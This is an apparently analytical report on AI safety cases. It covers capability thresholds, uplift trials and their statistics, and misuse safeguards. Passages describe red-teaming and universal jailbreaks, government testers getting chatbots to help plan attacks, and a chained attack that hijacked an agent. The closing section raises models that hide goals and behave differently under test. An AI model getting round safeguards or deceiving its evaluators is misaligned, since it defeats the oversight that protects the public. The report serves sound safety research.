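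Claude Mythos Preview then completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps overall, but the three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps. The other seven averaged about 18, hardly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. The best attempts matter most for an inability argument, and an average of 16 or 18 steps gives little warning that a model is close to finishing.

In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. That change alone could be luck, because two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint also completed the industrial exercise, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence of a real improvement. The scope of a safety case has to specify the checkpoint, because the name "Mythos Preview" alone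 would cover both versions.

The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. When earlier models failed the exercise, this was good evidence of inability, because a model that can't take over an undefended network is very unlikely to take over a defended one. Now that models pass, the exercise can no longer support a claim that they are incapable. AISI is building harder versions with active defences.

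The next expiry may also come sooner than a developer plans for. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that the best models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

When a premise of a safety case no longer holds, the developer should make a new case or withdraw the model. Feakins and colleagues describe how engineers in other industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system is retired. However, Goemans and colleagues note that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

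### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

Since 2025, developers have several times added protections because they could not rule out that a model was dangerous, rather than waiting for proof that it was. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires a higher level of protection if a model has reached a capability threshold or if Anthropic has yet to determine that the model is sufficiently far below it.

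The rule first made a difference with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had judged the preceding model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although the model had shown some improvement on biological proxy tasks. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of these tasks, and some outside testers found it fundamentally different from any model they had tried. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that evaluations take longer as a model nears a threshold, and that the company had not yet determined whether Opus 4 had crossed this one. Anthropic released the model under the stricter standard, ASL-3, and reserved the right to relax the protections if further testing showed they were unnecessary.

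In July 2025, OpenAI reasoned similarly about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for its users. It treated the agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The agent did no better than earlier models on virology questions and scored below the median expert on laboratory protocols. Seven specialists who worked with it thought that it could significantly help people with laboratory experience, but that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement. OpenAI was cautious because its previous models had already been close to the threshold, and a series of small gains could together cross it.

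OpenAI applied the same reasoning to Astra before release. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on preliminary evaluations, it could not rule out that the model had Critical capability, its highest level. At that level OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release, so it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model met the Critical threshold.

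The finding rested partly on tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and turned them into a working attack in 29 hours. That version of the browser turned out to lack some protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. It also broke into a hardened operating system. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved far more of the challenges in Irregular's hardest set than the previous model did, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A developer could have emphasized that last result to argue that the model was not capable enough, but OpenAI based its case for release on safeguards.

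The reversed form, in which an inconclusive test leads to more protection, removes one of the bad incentives in the original because a developer gains nothing from weak testing. It also favors the less harmful error, since unnecessary filters block some legitimate work but missing filters could allow a catastrophe.

It has two weaknesses. The developer decides how much evidence is enough to rule out a dangerous capability, and none of these announcements gave a probability. Whether the model has that capability can also remain unresolved indefinitely once the protections are in place. In September 2026, fourteen months after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was still treating its newest model as High in biology as a precaution, and said laboratory trials might yet change the conclusion.

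### Where developers still argue from inability

When a developer cannot rule out that a model has reached one capability threshold, it usually makes an ordinary inability argument for the next. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 but ruled out the need for ASL-4. It also released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, whose results did not come near the ASL-3 threshold. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology while arguing that it fell below High in cybersecurity, where it performed about as well as its predecessor.

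Astra's release relied on two such arguments. The first is that the model does not reach High capability in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. Astra scored 78 percent on a set of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI places that score below its indicative threshold.

The second claim is that Astra falls below Critical in biology, a level that includes helping an expert develop a dangerous new threat. OpenAI assumes that designing something new is one of the bottlenecks to developing such a threat, and tests the model's ability to do so with four prediction tasks that are harmless in themselves. Where OpenAI tested both the standard model and a version trained not to refuse, the table gives the better result.

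| What the model had to predict | Astra | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How single mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How readily bat coronaviruses enter the cells of various mammals | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus and its bacterial host evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

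On the last three tasks, the two versions scored about the same, so refusals were probably not hiding much ability. The thresholds have weaker support, since OpenAI calls them difficult to set for those tasks and based them largely on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

Weakness on these four tasks may also not show that the model is below the Critical level as a whole. Weak design skills keep a model below that level only if its user can't make up for them, and the user here is by definition an expert. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra before release, found that Astra was the first model to produce workable protein designs within the time and computing limits of SecureBio's design task.

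## Evidence about uplift: trials, tests and expert judgement

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give the model to some people, withhold it from others and compare how often each group succeeds. Much of the evidence developers publish is less direct and comes from testing the model alone or asking experts how much it would help. The table ranks four kinds of evidence, starting with the one that needs the fewest assumptions to support a claim about uplift.

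| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial with people | How much access to the model changed success on the trial's tasks, for people like the participants | Whether the tasks stand in well for the real one, or what more skilled users could do |
| Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model | That the model can give such help at all | How often ordinary users would get it, or how they would do without it |
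| Automated test of knowledge or skill | What the model can do by itself, cheaply enough to repeat for every version | Whether a person could put the answers to use |
| Survey or forecast | What informed people expect, including about things nobody may test | Whether they are right |

The order reflects how directly each kind of evidence bears on uplift, not its quality. A trial with a dozen participants can be weaker evidence than a thorough red-team exercise. The kinds also overlap, since experts often grade the plans that trial participants write.

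### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest uplift trial in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience worked alone on five harmless tasks that together model the production of a virus. All participants first had four hours of training in using language models. They were then randomly assigned to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people).

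The participants had 39 sessions of four hours each and could attempt a task as often as they liked. They knew only the goal of each task and had to work out the method and materials themselves. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues registered in advance that their main outcome would be completion of the three central tasks.

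Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed all three, as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 percent). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of those with models succeeded, against 55.3 percent of those without, just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the gap was wider and significant (79.7 against 62.5 percent, P = 0.025). However, Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so one significant result is weak evidence.

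They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. At 21 of these steps, more people succeeded in the group with models than in the other group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a group that leads early in a task tends to stay ahead at the later steps.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. If the analysis makes the right assumptions, there is a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 percent credible interval), and an 85.5 percent probability that the models help at all. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome, but it suggests that a modest benefit is more likely than none.

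### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The main result does not show that language models give novices no meaningful uplift, although a developer might cite it as proof. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the models had made no difference. The data here were unsurprising, so they are compatible with no effect, but also with effects of many other sizes.

The confidence interval for the difference between the two completion rates shows which ones:

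- Difference: 4/77 − 5/76 = 0.052 − 0.066 = −0.014, or −1.4 percentage points.
- Standard error: √(0.052 × 0.948/77 + 0.066 × 0.934/76) = 0.038.
- 95 percent interval: −0.014 ± 1.96 × 0.038, or about −9 to +6 points.

This formula is rough when so few people succeed, but Newcombe's method, which suits small counts better, gives a similar range of about −10 to +7 percentage points. At the upper end, models would raise a novice's chance of success from 6.6 to nearly 13 percent. Hong and colleagues' own interval for the ratio of the two rates is 0.24 to 2.62. If "meaningful" means multiplying the chance of success by 1.5 or more, the trial neither supports nor refutes the claim.

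Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. About 75 people per group would have given them a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference. At the completion rate they saw in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures, though they acknowledge that the low completion rates limit what the main result can show. The conclusion is accurate for the 153 people studied, but the interval does not support so strong a claim about novices in general.

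### Setting a margin in advance

To support the negative claim, a developer has to reverse the test. It first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest effect it will treat as too small to matter. It then has to show that the true effect is smaller, which in practice means the upper end of the confidence interval must fall below the margin. A full equivalence test also sets a limit in the other direction, but the developer doesn't need to rule out that the model makes novices worse at building weapons. Drug regulators use similar margins to decide whether a new medicine is unacceptably worse than an old one.

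The table applies a margin of 5 percentage points to the laboratory trial and to two invented ones.

| Trial | Success without models | Success with models | Difference in points (95% interval) | Significant difference? | "No meaningful uplift" supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 5 of 76 | 4 of 77 | −1.4 (−8.8 to +6.1) | No | No |
| Same rates, ten times as many people | 50 of 760 | 40 of 770 | −1.4 (−3.7 to +1.0) | No | Yes |
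| Small but real benefit | 99 of 1,500 | 135 of 1,500 | +2.4 (+0.5 to +4.3) | Yes | Yes |

In the last trial the models clearly help, but by less than the margin. A significance test checks only whether an effect exists, not whether it is large enough to matter.

A trial has to be large to support the claim that a model gives novices little or no uplift. Suppose a share p of novices succeed whether or not they have the model. To have a 90 percent chance of ruling out an increase of m, each group needs about 10.5 × 2p(1 − p)/m² people. If p is 6.6 percent and m is 5 percentage points, that is about 520 people per group. Halving m quadruples the number to roughly 2,100.

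If a developer states the margin as a ratio, it can run a trial with fewer people by choosing easier tasks. Ruling out a 1.5-fold increase in the success rate takes about 1,800 people per group when 6.6 percent succeed without the model, but only about 130 when half do. But a task that half of novices can finish with an internet search is probably a poor proxy for making a weapon.

The developer has to fix the margin before the trial, or it can pick one that the results happen to meet. It also has to justify the margin by how many people might attempt an attack and how much harm a successful one would do. A margin of five percentage points is hard to defend when the baseline is 6.6 percent, because it would allow an increase of about three quarters. No trial can show that a model is below the chemical and biological thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind until those companies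 specify numerically how much uplift would cross them.

Requiring a margin also improves the developer's incentives. A small trial favours the developer when a lack of significance counts as reassurance, but its wide interval will rarely meet a margin. The developer can still benefit from carelessness that makes the two groups more alike. In the laboratory trial, 25 people left early or missed too many sessions and counted as failures, 40 percent of the group with language models never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and four people in the internet group admitted to occasional use of AI tools. A developer relying on a margin should therefore also report the results for participants who followed the plan, and meet the margin there too.

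### When nobody succeeds

Sometimes no participant completes the task. Suppose 60 novices attempt the proxy tasks with M, the model in the running example, and all fail. If each has a chance p of succeeding, the probability of 60 failures is (1 − p)<sup>60</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound on p is 4.9 percent, the value at which this probability equals 5 percent. For n attempts that all fail, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and for n = 60 it gives 5 percent.

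If all 60 novices in a trial fail, the result is still compatible with a success rate of one in twenty, so about fifty out of a thousand similar people might succeed. Lowering that upper bound to 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 attempts without a success.

The bound also limits uplift in percentage points, even without a comparison group, because the increase can't be larger than the success rate with the model. It does not limit uplift measured as a ratio. If M raised a novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the increase would be a hundredfold, but the probability that 60 novices all failed would still be more than half (0.99<sup>60</sup> = 0.55).

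The rule assumes that the attempts are independent and that the participants resemble the people the claim is about. If six novices each made ten attempts, these would not count as 60 independent attempts. Automated tests can easily supply thousands of attempts, but they set a bound only on what the model does alone, not on what people do with it.

### Trials of planning

Before 2025, published studies with human participants mostly tested planning and information retrieval, not laboratory work. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND found no significant difference in how workable the plans were (P = 0.64).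 With only 15 teams, the study was likely to detect only a very large effect, and its models dated from summer 2023. OpenAI's January 2024 study also involved no laboratory work. Hong and colleagues describe the few hands-on laboratory studies they mention before theirs, including one by Anthropic, as very small, short or both.

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, designed a larger study of planning. They defined "non-expert" by setting minimum and maximum levels of education for participants. The study had three groups. One planned an attack with the model from the start, one planned without it, and one planned without it on the first day and used it to revise on the second. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

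The design separates help with writing a plan from help with improving one, which matters because an attacker may already have a plan. But nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the second day's improvement may have come from the extra day of work.

Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. They count uplift as material only if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. This is a sensible rule for confirming uplift, but failing to meet it is not evidence of safety. Their results therefore do not show that uplift was absent for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

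### Asking people how much a model helps

Trials take months, and developers release new models faster than that. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. For newer models, developers often rely on the judgement of the people who used them.

Anthropic tested the uplift from Claude Mythos 5.2, a later version of the model whose uplift it had called significant in June 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes passages from the system card. Participants in two scenarios had 16 hours to complete a difficult design task with the model. In one scenario, 13 of 16 said they could not have finished in that time without it, and in the other, 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model.

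These figures suggest a large saving of time, but they are guesses, and the passages do not describe anyone making the comparison. The same graders gave no plan more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so saving time did not produce a workable plan. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the model stays below the company's threshold for novel weapons, but objects that Anthropic does not say what higher figure would have crossed that threshold.

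The laboratory trial gives reason to distrust judgements of this kind. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without language models became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while people who had the models became less convinced that they were helping. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the models would have helped the two groups differently, so at least one group's judgement was probably becoming less accurate.

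Forecasts made before the trial were also inaccurate. Experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, expected 12 percent of novices to complete the core tasks without models and 27 percent with them. That 15-point gain is far outside the interval of about −9 to +6, but the forecast ratio of 2.25 is inside the interval for the ratio. The forecasters clearly misjudged how hard the tasks were, but they may have been less wrong about how much models multiply the chance of success.

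Expert judgement is still necessary for questions that cannot be tested, such as whether a proxy task resembles the real one. It is more credible when the same experts have made predictions that a trial later checked.

### Whether a test measures the right thing

Social scientists use "construct validity" to mean the degree to which a test provides evidence about the real-world quality it is meant to measure. Bean, Hafner and colleagues apply the idea to AI in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*. They reviewed more than 400 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) and found that about half of the papers presenting them did not clearly define what they were measuring.

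Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives the example of a model that can find errors testers have planted in a published biology laboratory procedure, but may not be able to help someone work out why a real experiment failed. The two abilities may overlap, but the first is not direct evidence of the second. Question format also matters, because picking the right answer from a list is easier than producing it.

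By 2025, the best models outscored experts on difficult biology benchmarks, and Hong and colleagues chose models with high scores for their laboratory trial. Novices who used them still completed no more of the core sequence than novices who did not. One explanation is that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. In the DNA assembly task, the models often proposed incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching.

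The other explanation is that the novices did not use the models effectively, in which case the trial understates what better-trained users could do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The participants also didn't have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately, so the results do not show how well novices would do on a whole project.

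Trials on computers have had very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked for up to 13 hours on biology problems that need no laboratory. Those with language models did significantly better on nearly all the tasks than those with only the internet, and they beat experts on several benchmarks. The simplest explanation for the contrast is that language models help novices much more with answering questions than with manual work, though differences in the models or participants may also be partly responsible. A developer would miss the uplift in answering questions by running only the laboratory trial, and might wrongly assume that it extends to laboratory work after running only the computer trial.

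Automated tests are now especially hard to interpret because models score so highly on them. A low score used to be fairly good evidence that a model could not help much. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how quickly LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests from July 2024, stopped providing such evidence. Two months later, an OpenAI model scored 75 percent on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, close to the 79 percent scored by human experts with internet access. But a high score does not prove uplift. Epoch AI's 2025 review, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, concluded that developers' tests were not strong evidence that language models let amateurs build bioweapons. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections, because the tests left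 the danger plausible.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) concerns tests of how a model behaves rather than what it can do. Its main example of poor construct validity is the refusal rate. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on refusals while failing people who need support. Measuring uplift by counting dangerous-looking answers is a similar mistake, because an answer can alarm an expert and still be useless to a novice.

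Much of Anthropic's advice also applies to uplift. It wants developers to define what they are measuring before they test, involve both measurement specialists and subject experts, report statistical uncertainty, and check AI graders against human experts. According to Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic warns that AI graders can overlook harmful content and favour longer answers. Favouring longer answers would be a serious fault in an uplift trial, since plans written with a language model may well be longer.

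Anthropic also separates tests that observe how a model behaves from tests of whether a particular change caused the behaviour. Claims of uplift are causal, and a benchmark score only records what the model did, so the score can't establish uplift without further argument.

The best check on a test is to compare its results with what happens in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes such a check for tests of whether models respect warnings. Models behaved differently in tests and in real use, but those that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. Nobody can run this check on tests of weapons uplift, because there is no usable record of real attempts with and without a model. Developers could instead check whether novices' success in laboratory trials rises with benchmark scores from one generation of models to the next. That would require a series of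 trials with comparable tasks and participants.

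## The argument that safeguards prevent misuse

If testing shows that M can help a novice make a weapon, or fails to rule this out, the developer needs a safeguards argument before releasing M. The argument must show that protective measures keep the remaining misuse to an acceptable level. OpenAI requires something like this for a model with High capability, which it will not release until the risks are "sufficiently minimized".

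The developer has to specify which requests are dangerous, describe the safeguards against them, and estimate how much misuse still gets through. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan together are enough. Outsiders should either collect some of the evidence or check it. In the first step, the developer turns rules for users into requirements for itself. For example, if a usage policy forbids people to carry out cyberattacks with the model, the matching safeguard requirement commits the developer to preventing those attacks.

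### Dangerous requests and the measures against them

Many requests are for help that both scientists and attackers could use. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* (2026) describes one that Anthropic blocked, for help with a grant application to study changes that make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic accepted that such work could lead to better vaccines, but was suspicious partly because the research was to take place at a military institute. A filter that looked only at the science would have missed that detail. The developer should therefore report how often its filters block legitimate researchers as well as how often they miss attackers.

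The AI Security Institute sorts safeguards against misuse by what they do. System safeguards stop a person who has access to the model from getting harmful help. They include training the model to refuse and using separate models, called classifiers, to check requests and answers. Access safeguards, such as identity checks and account bans, keep dangerous people out. Maintenance safeguards keep the others effective as attackers learn, for instance by paying people to report weaknesses and repairing them. The institute's principles don't cover theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model.

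### From red-team hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents a full argument for a hypothetical AI assistant. The top claim is that the assistant with its safeguards adds no more expected harm than a threshold T, which could be a number of deaths per year. The attacker in this example is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt.

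Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, using any wording they like, and the developer scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's). A curve for each red-teamer shows how many requests they fulfilled after a given time spent evading the safeguards. Constant account bans would slow the exercise down, so instead of banning red-teamers, the developer tells them when it would have done so and adds a time penalty. A second team works out how large that penalty should be by trying to get around the identity checks.

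The uplift model turns this time into expected harm per year, R:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the harm from a successful one, f(t) describes how long novices keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Experts estimate p(t) both without the assistant and with an unprotected version of it. The developer gets the curve for the protected assistant by adding the red team's evasion time to the unprotected curve. The uplift is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant.

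Safeguards can be useful even if people can evade them, because evasion takes time. In an invented example, suppose a novice needs 60 answers and can get two a day from an unprotected assistant, which would take 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds a day per answer, the total rises to 90 days. If 20 in 100 novices would persist for 30 days but only 4 for 90, the safeguards stop four fifths of those who would otherwise have finished.

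Taken literally, the formula can also give a heavily protected assistant a negative uplift, because it assumes that novices keep making the same requests however long evading the safeguards takes. Novices could instead give up on the assistant and work without it, so the developer should never set the chance of success below what a novice could achieve without AI.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and acknowledge that some are false, though they think a developer can make all of them conservative. The assumption that the number of attempts is fixed is especially doubtful, because a capable assistant might encourage people who would otherwise never have tried. So is the assumption that attempts are independent, because one person can publish a method that helps others.

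After release, the red team keeps looking for new attack methods wherever attackers might find them. If the model predicts that risk will exceed the threshold T, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues test this deadline by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the safeguards for essentially any request. With their example figures, risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices still needed time to finish their attempts. They leave open the case of harm that takes only a few days or a few requests, for which a month would be far too long. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak attracts no additional attackers.

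### How much depends on the share that gets through

As a simpler, invented example, suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 percent without the model, and unrestricted help for every attacker would multiply it by five, to 0.5 percent. If safeguards deny help to a share s of attempts, the chance is 0.1% × s + 0.5% × (1 − s).

| Attempts denied help | Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Added by the model, in percentage points |
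|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.104% | 0.004 |
| 90% | 0.14% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.30% | 0.20 |
| None | 0.50% | 0.40 |

The added risk is five times as large when safeguards deny 50 percent of attempts as when they deny 90 percent. With 90 percent denied, unrestricted help would have to multiply the risk by 21 to add as much risk as a multiplier of 5 adds with 50 percent denied. An error of a factor of ten in the baseline would change every figure in the table by the same factor. But the baseline is unlikely to change suddenly, whereas a single jailbreak could move the model from the second row to the last.

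The share of attempts denied is also poorly known. Suppose the developer promises to add no more than 0.05 percentage points of risk, which requires denying at least 87.5 percent of attempts. If a red team gets help in 10 of 100 attempts, the 95 percent interval for the true share that gets through is about 5 to 17 percent. The added risk could then be between 0.02 and 0.07 percentage points, so the developer couldn't tell whether it had kept its promise.

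That interval covers only chance variation, not the possibility that the people who get through are the most dangerous ones. If the successful 10 percent would have accounted for half of the original risk, the yearly chance is 0.3 percent. The developer also can't use the share of *requests* its filters block in place of the share of people stopped, because someone who fails nine times and succeeds on the tenth has still obtained help.

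### Red-teamers and real attackers

Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers who are better at evasion than novices, have at least the same resources, earn large rewards for success and own no shares in the company. These conditions make the red team more likely to evade the safeguards faster than a real attacker would, so that any error overstates the risk of misuse rather than understating it.

Even well-motivated human testers can miss weaknesses in safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports a 2026 comparison between an automated red-teaming system and the public bounties for defeating its biological weapons filters. Both attempted the same eight questions against three generations of filters. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months. A developer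 that estimated evasion time from the bounties alone would overestimate the protection against anyone with a similar tool. Few novices may have such a tool now, but a safety case covering the coming year has to allow for them getting one. Anthropic acknowledges that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that all four eventually supplied information that could help plan an attack on a crowd or the electricity grid, within 12 hours of testing each. That delay would be a small obstacle for someone prepared to spend weeks. Only one company suspended an investigator's account, and only after testing had ended.

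Anthropic objected that the GAO had not shown any advantage over an internet search. The objection is fair about uplift, but it doesn't affect the finding that the safeguards failed. The test also provides little evidence about filters for biological weapons, which are separate and often stricter.

### Whether the layers fail together

Developers combine safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection and says that if one fails, the others help prevent harm or alert the company. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail independently. If two filters each miss 10 percent of dangerous requests, and their misses are independent, 1 percent get past both. If both filters miss the same requests, 10 percent get through, so the second filter adds no protection.

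Weaknesses can also combine. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found software flaws in ChatGPT agent that at first seemed useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a weakness in the AI agent itself, and OpenAI reported that the resulting attack worked about half the time. The attack took over the agent rather than persuading it to give dangerous advice, but a misuse safety case that assessed each layer of safeguards alone could also miss weaknesses that are dangerous in combination.

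Clymer and colleagues avoid much of the problem by having red-teamers attack most of the safeguards together, which measures joint failure directly. This isn't yet normal practice. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds that current evaluations mostly examine model-level safeguards and leave out others, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It recommends a separate assessment for each major way of offering a model.

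In a 2025 NBC News test, GPT-5 refused all 20 harmful requests, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions*. But ChatGPT sometimes switched users who reached a usage limit to a smaller model, which complied in 49 percent of attempts. A safety case for GPT-5 alone would not have covered everyone using ChatGPT. Even for GPT-5, 20 refusals are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 percent, if the requests are treated as independent.

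### Eleven months without filters

The argument assumes that safeguards stay in place, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, describes a case in which that assumption failed. Anthropic's biological filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, and many of the vendors had no screening that could have stopped a malicious applicant.

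A single setting, intended for internal use, had turned off both the blocking and the logging of dangerous requests. Blocking was meant to prevent misuse and logging to reveal it, but the two layers shared a point of failure.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the human users had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

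The conclusion is plausible, but the review could have missed misuse. Anthropic itself thought that an attacker could probably have got a job at a vendor through a red-teaming role, where malicious requests would have looked most normal. If the 30 came from the 378 flagged red-teaming conversations, finding nothing in them is still compatible with as many as 34 cases of misuse in that group. Misuse may also have occurred in conversations that Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

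Anthropic changed its assessment of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low" and said, rightly, that the discovery made other unknown problems of this kind more likely. The Next Web describes a second incident, in which contractors used a stolen access key to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it found out through an outside tip.

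Both incidents bear on the month that Clymer and colleagues allow for a response, because that month starts only when the developer notices the risk. In their simulation, three months without working safeguards were enough to cross the threshold, and Anthropic's gap lasted eleven months. Their evidence that safeguards will stay in place is that the developer has committed to keeping them and outsiders seem unlikely to remove them. A safety case also needs evidence that the developer would notice if it had switched off the safeguards itself.

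### When the weights leave the developer

Someone who obtains a model's weights can run the model on other computers, where the developer's classifiers, account checks and monitoring no longer apply. The model's trained refusals remain at first, but that person can remove them with further training. In the invented example, the share of attempts denied help then falls towards zero, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe rises towards 0.5 percent.

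A safeguards argument therefore needs a separate argument about security. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the weights leak and give every attacker unrestricted help. The expected yearly chance of a catastrophe is then 0.9 × 0.14% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.176%, so the added risk nearly doubles from 0.04 to 0.076 percentage points. This estimate would be too high if a thief kept the weights secret, but the developer could not recall them if the thief later shared them.

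An attacker can also try to copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training another model on its answers. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed what it called an "industrial-scale, covert campaign" of this kind. According to Mint, it was the only case in Anthropic's misuse report that involved the company's most powerful class of models. The copy may be less capable, but it lacks the original developer's safeguards and has only those its makers choose to add.

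When a developer publishes a model's weights, people who want to misuse the model don't have to steal them. In the NBC News test, two models that OpenAI had released for anyone to download answered 97.2 percent of 250 harmful requests. For a capable model with public weights, the developer has to argue that the help it gives to misusers adds too little risk to matter, or that society's defences will improve enough to offset the risk. Clymer and colleagues mention the argument about society's defences but don't include it in their case.

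## The argument that a model will not try to cause harm

In a disposition argument, developers claim that a model could cause serious harm but will not try to. They need this argument when a model is too capable for an inability argument and people no longer check most of its work. In an argument from external control, developers instead assume that the model will try to cause harm, and rely on monitoring and restrictions to stop it.

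It is harder to show that a model will not try to cause harm than to show that it cannot cause harm or that a safeguard is strong, because most of the evidence comes from the model itself. A model with something to hide might change its behaviour, answers and written reasoning when it is tested. A model that behaves well only in order to be released can produce the same test results as one that behaves well regardless. Developers also use models to grade tests of other models, so the grading could be distorted too.

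### Scheming and evaluation awareness

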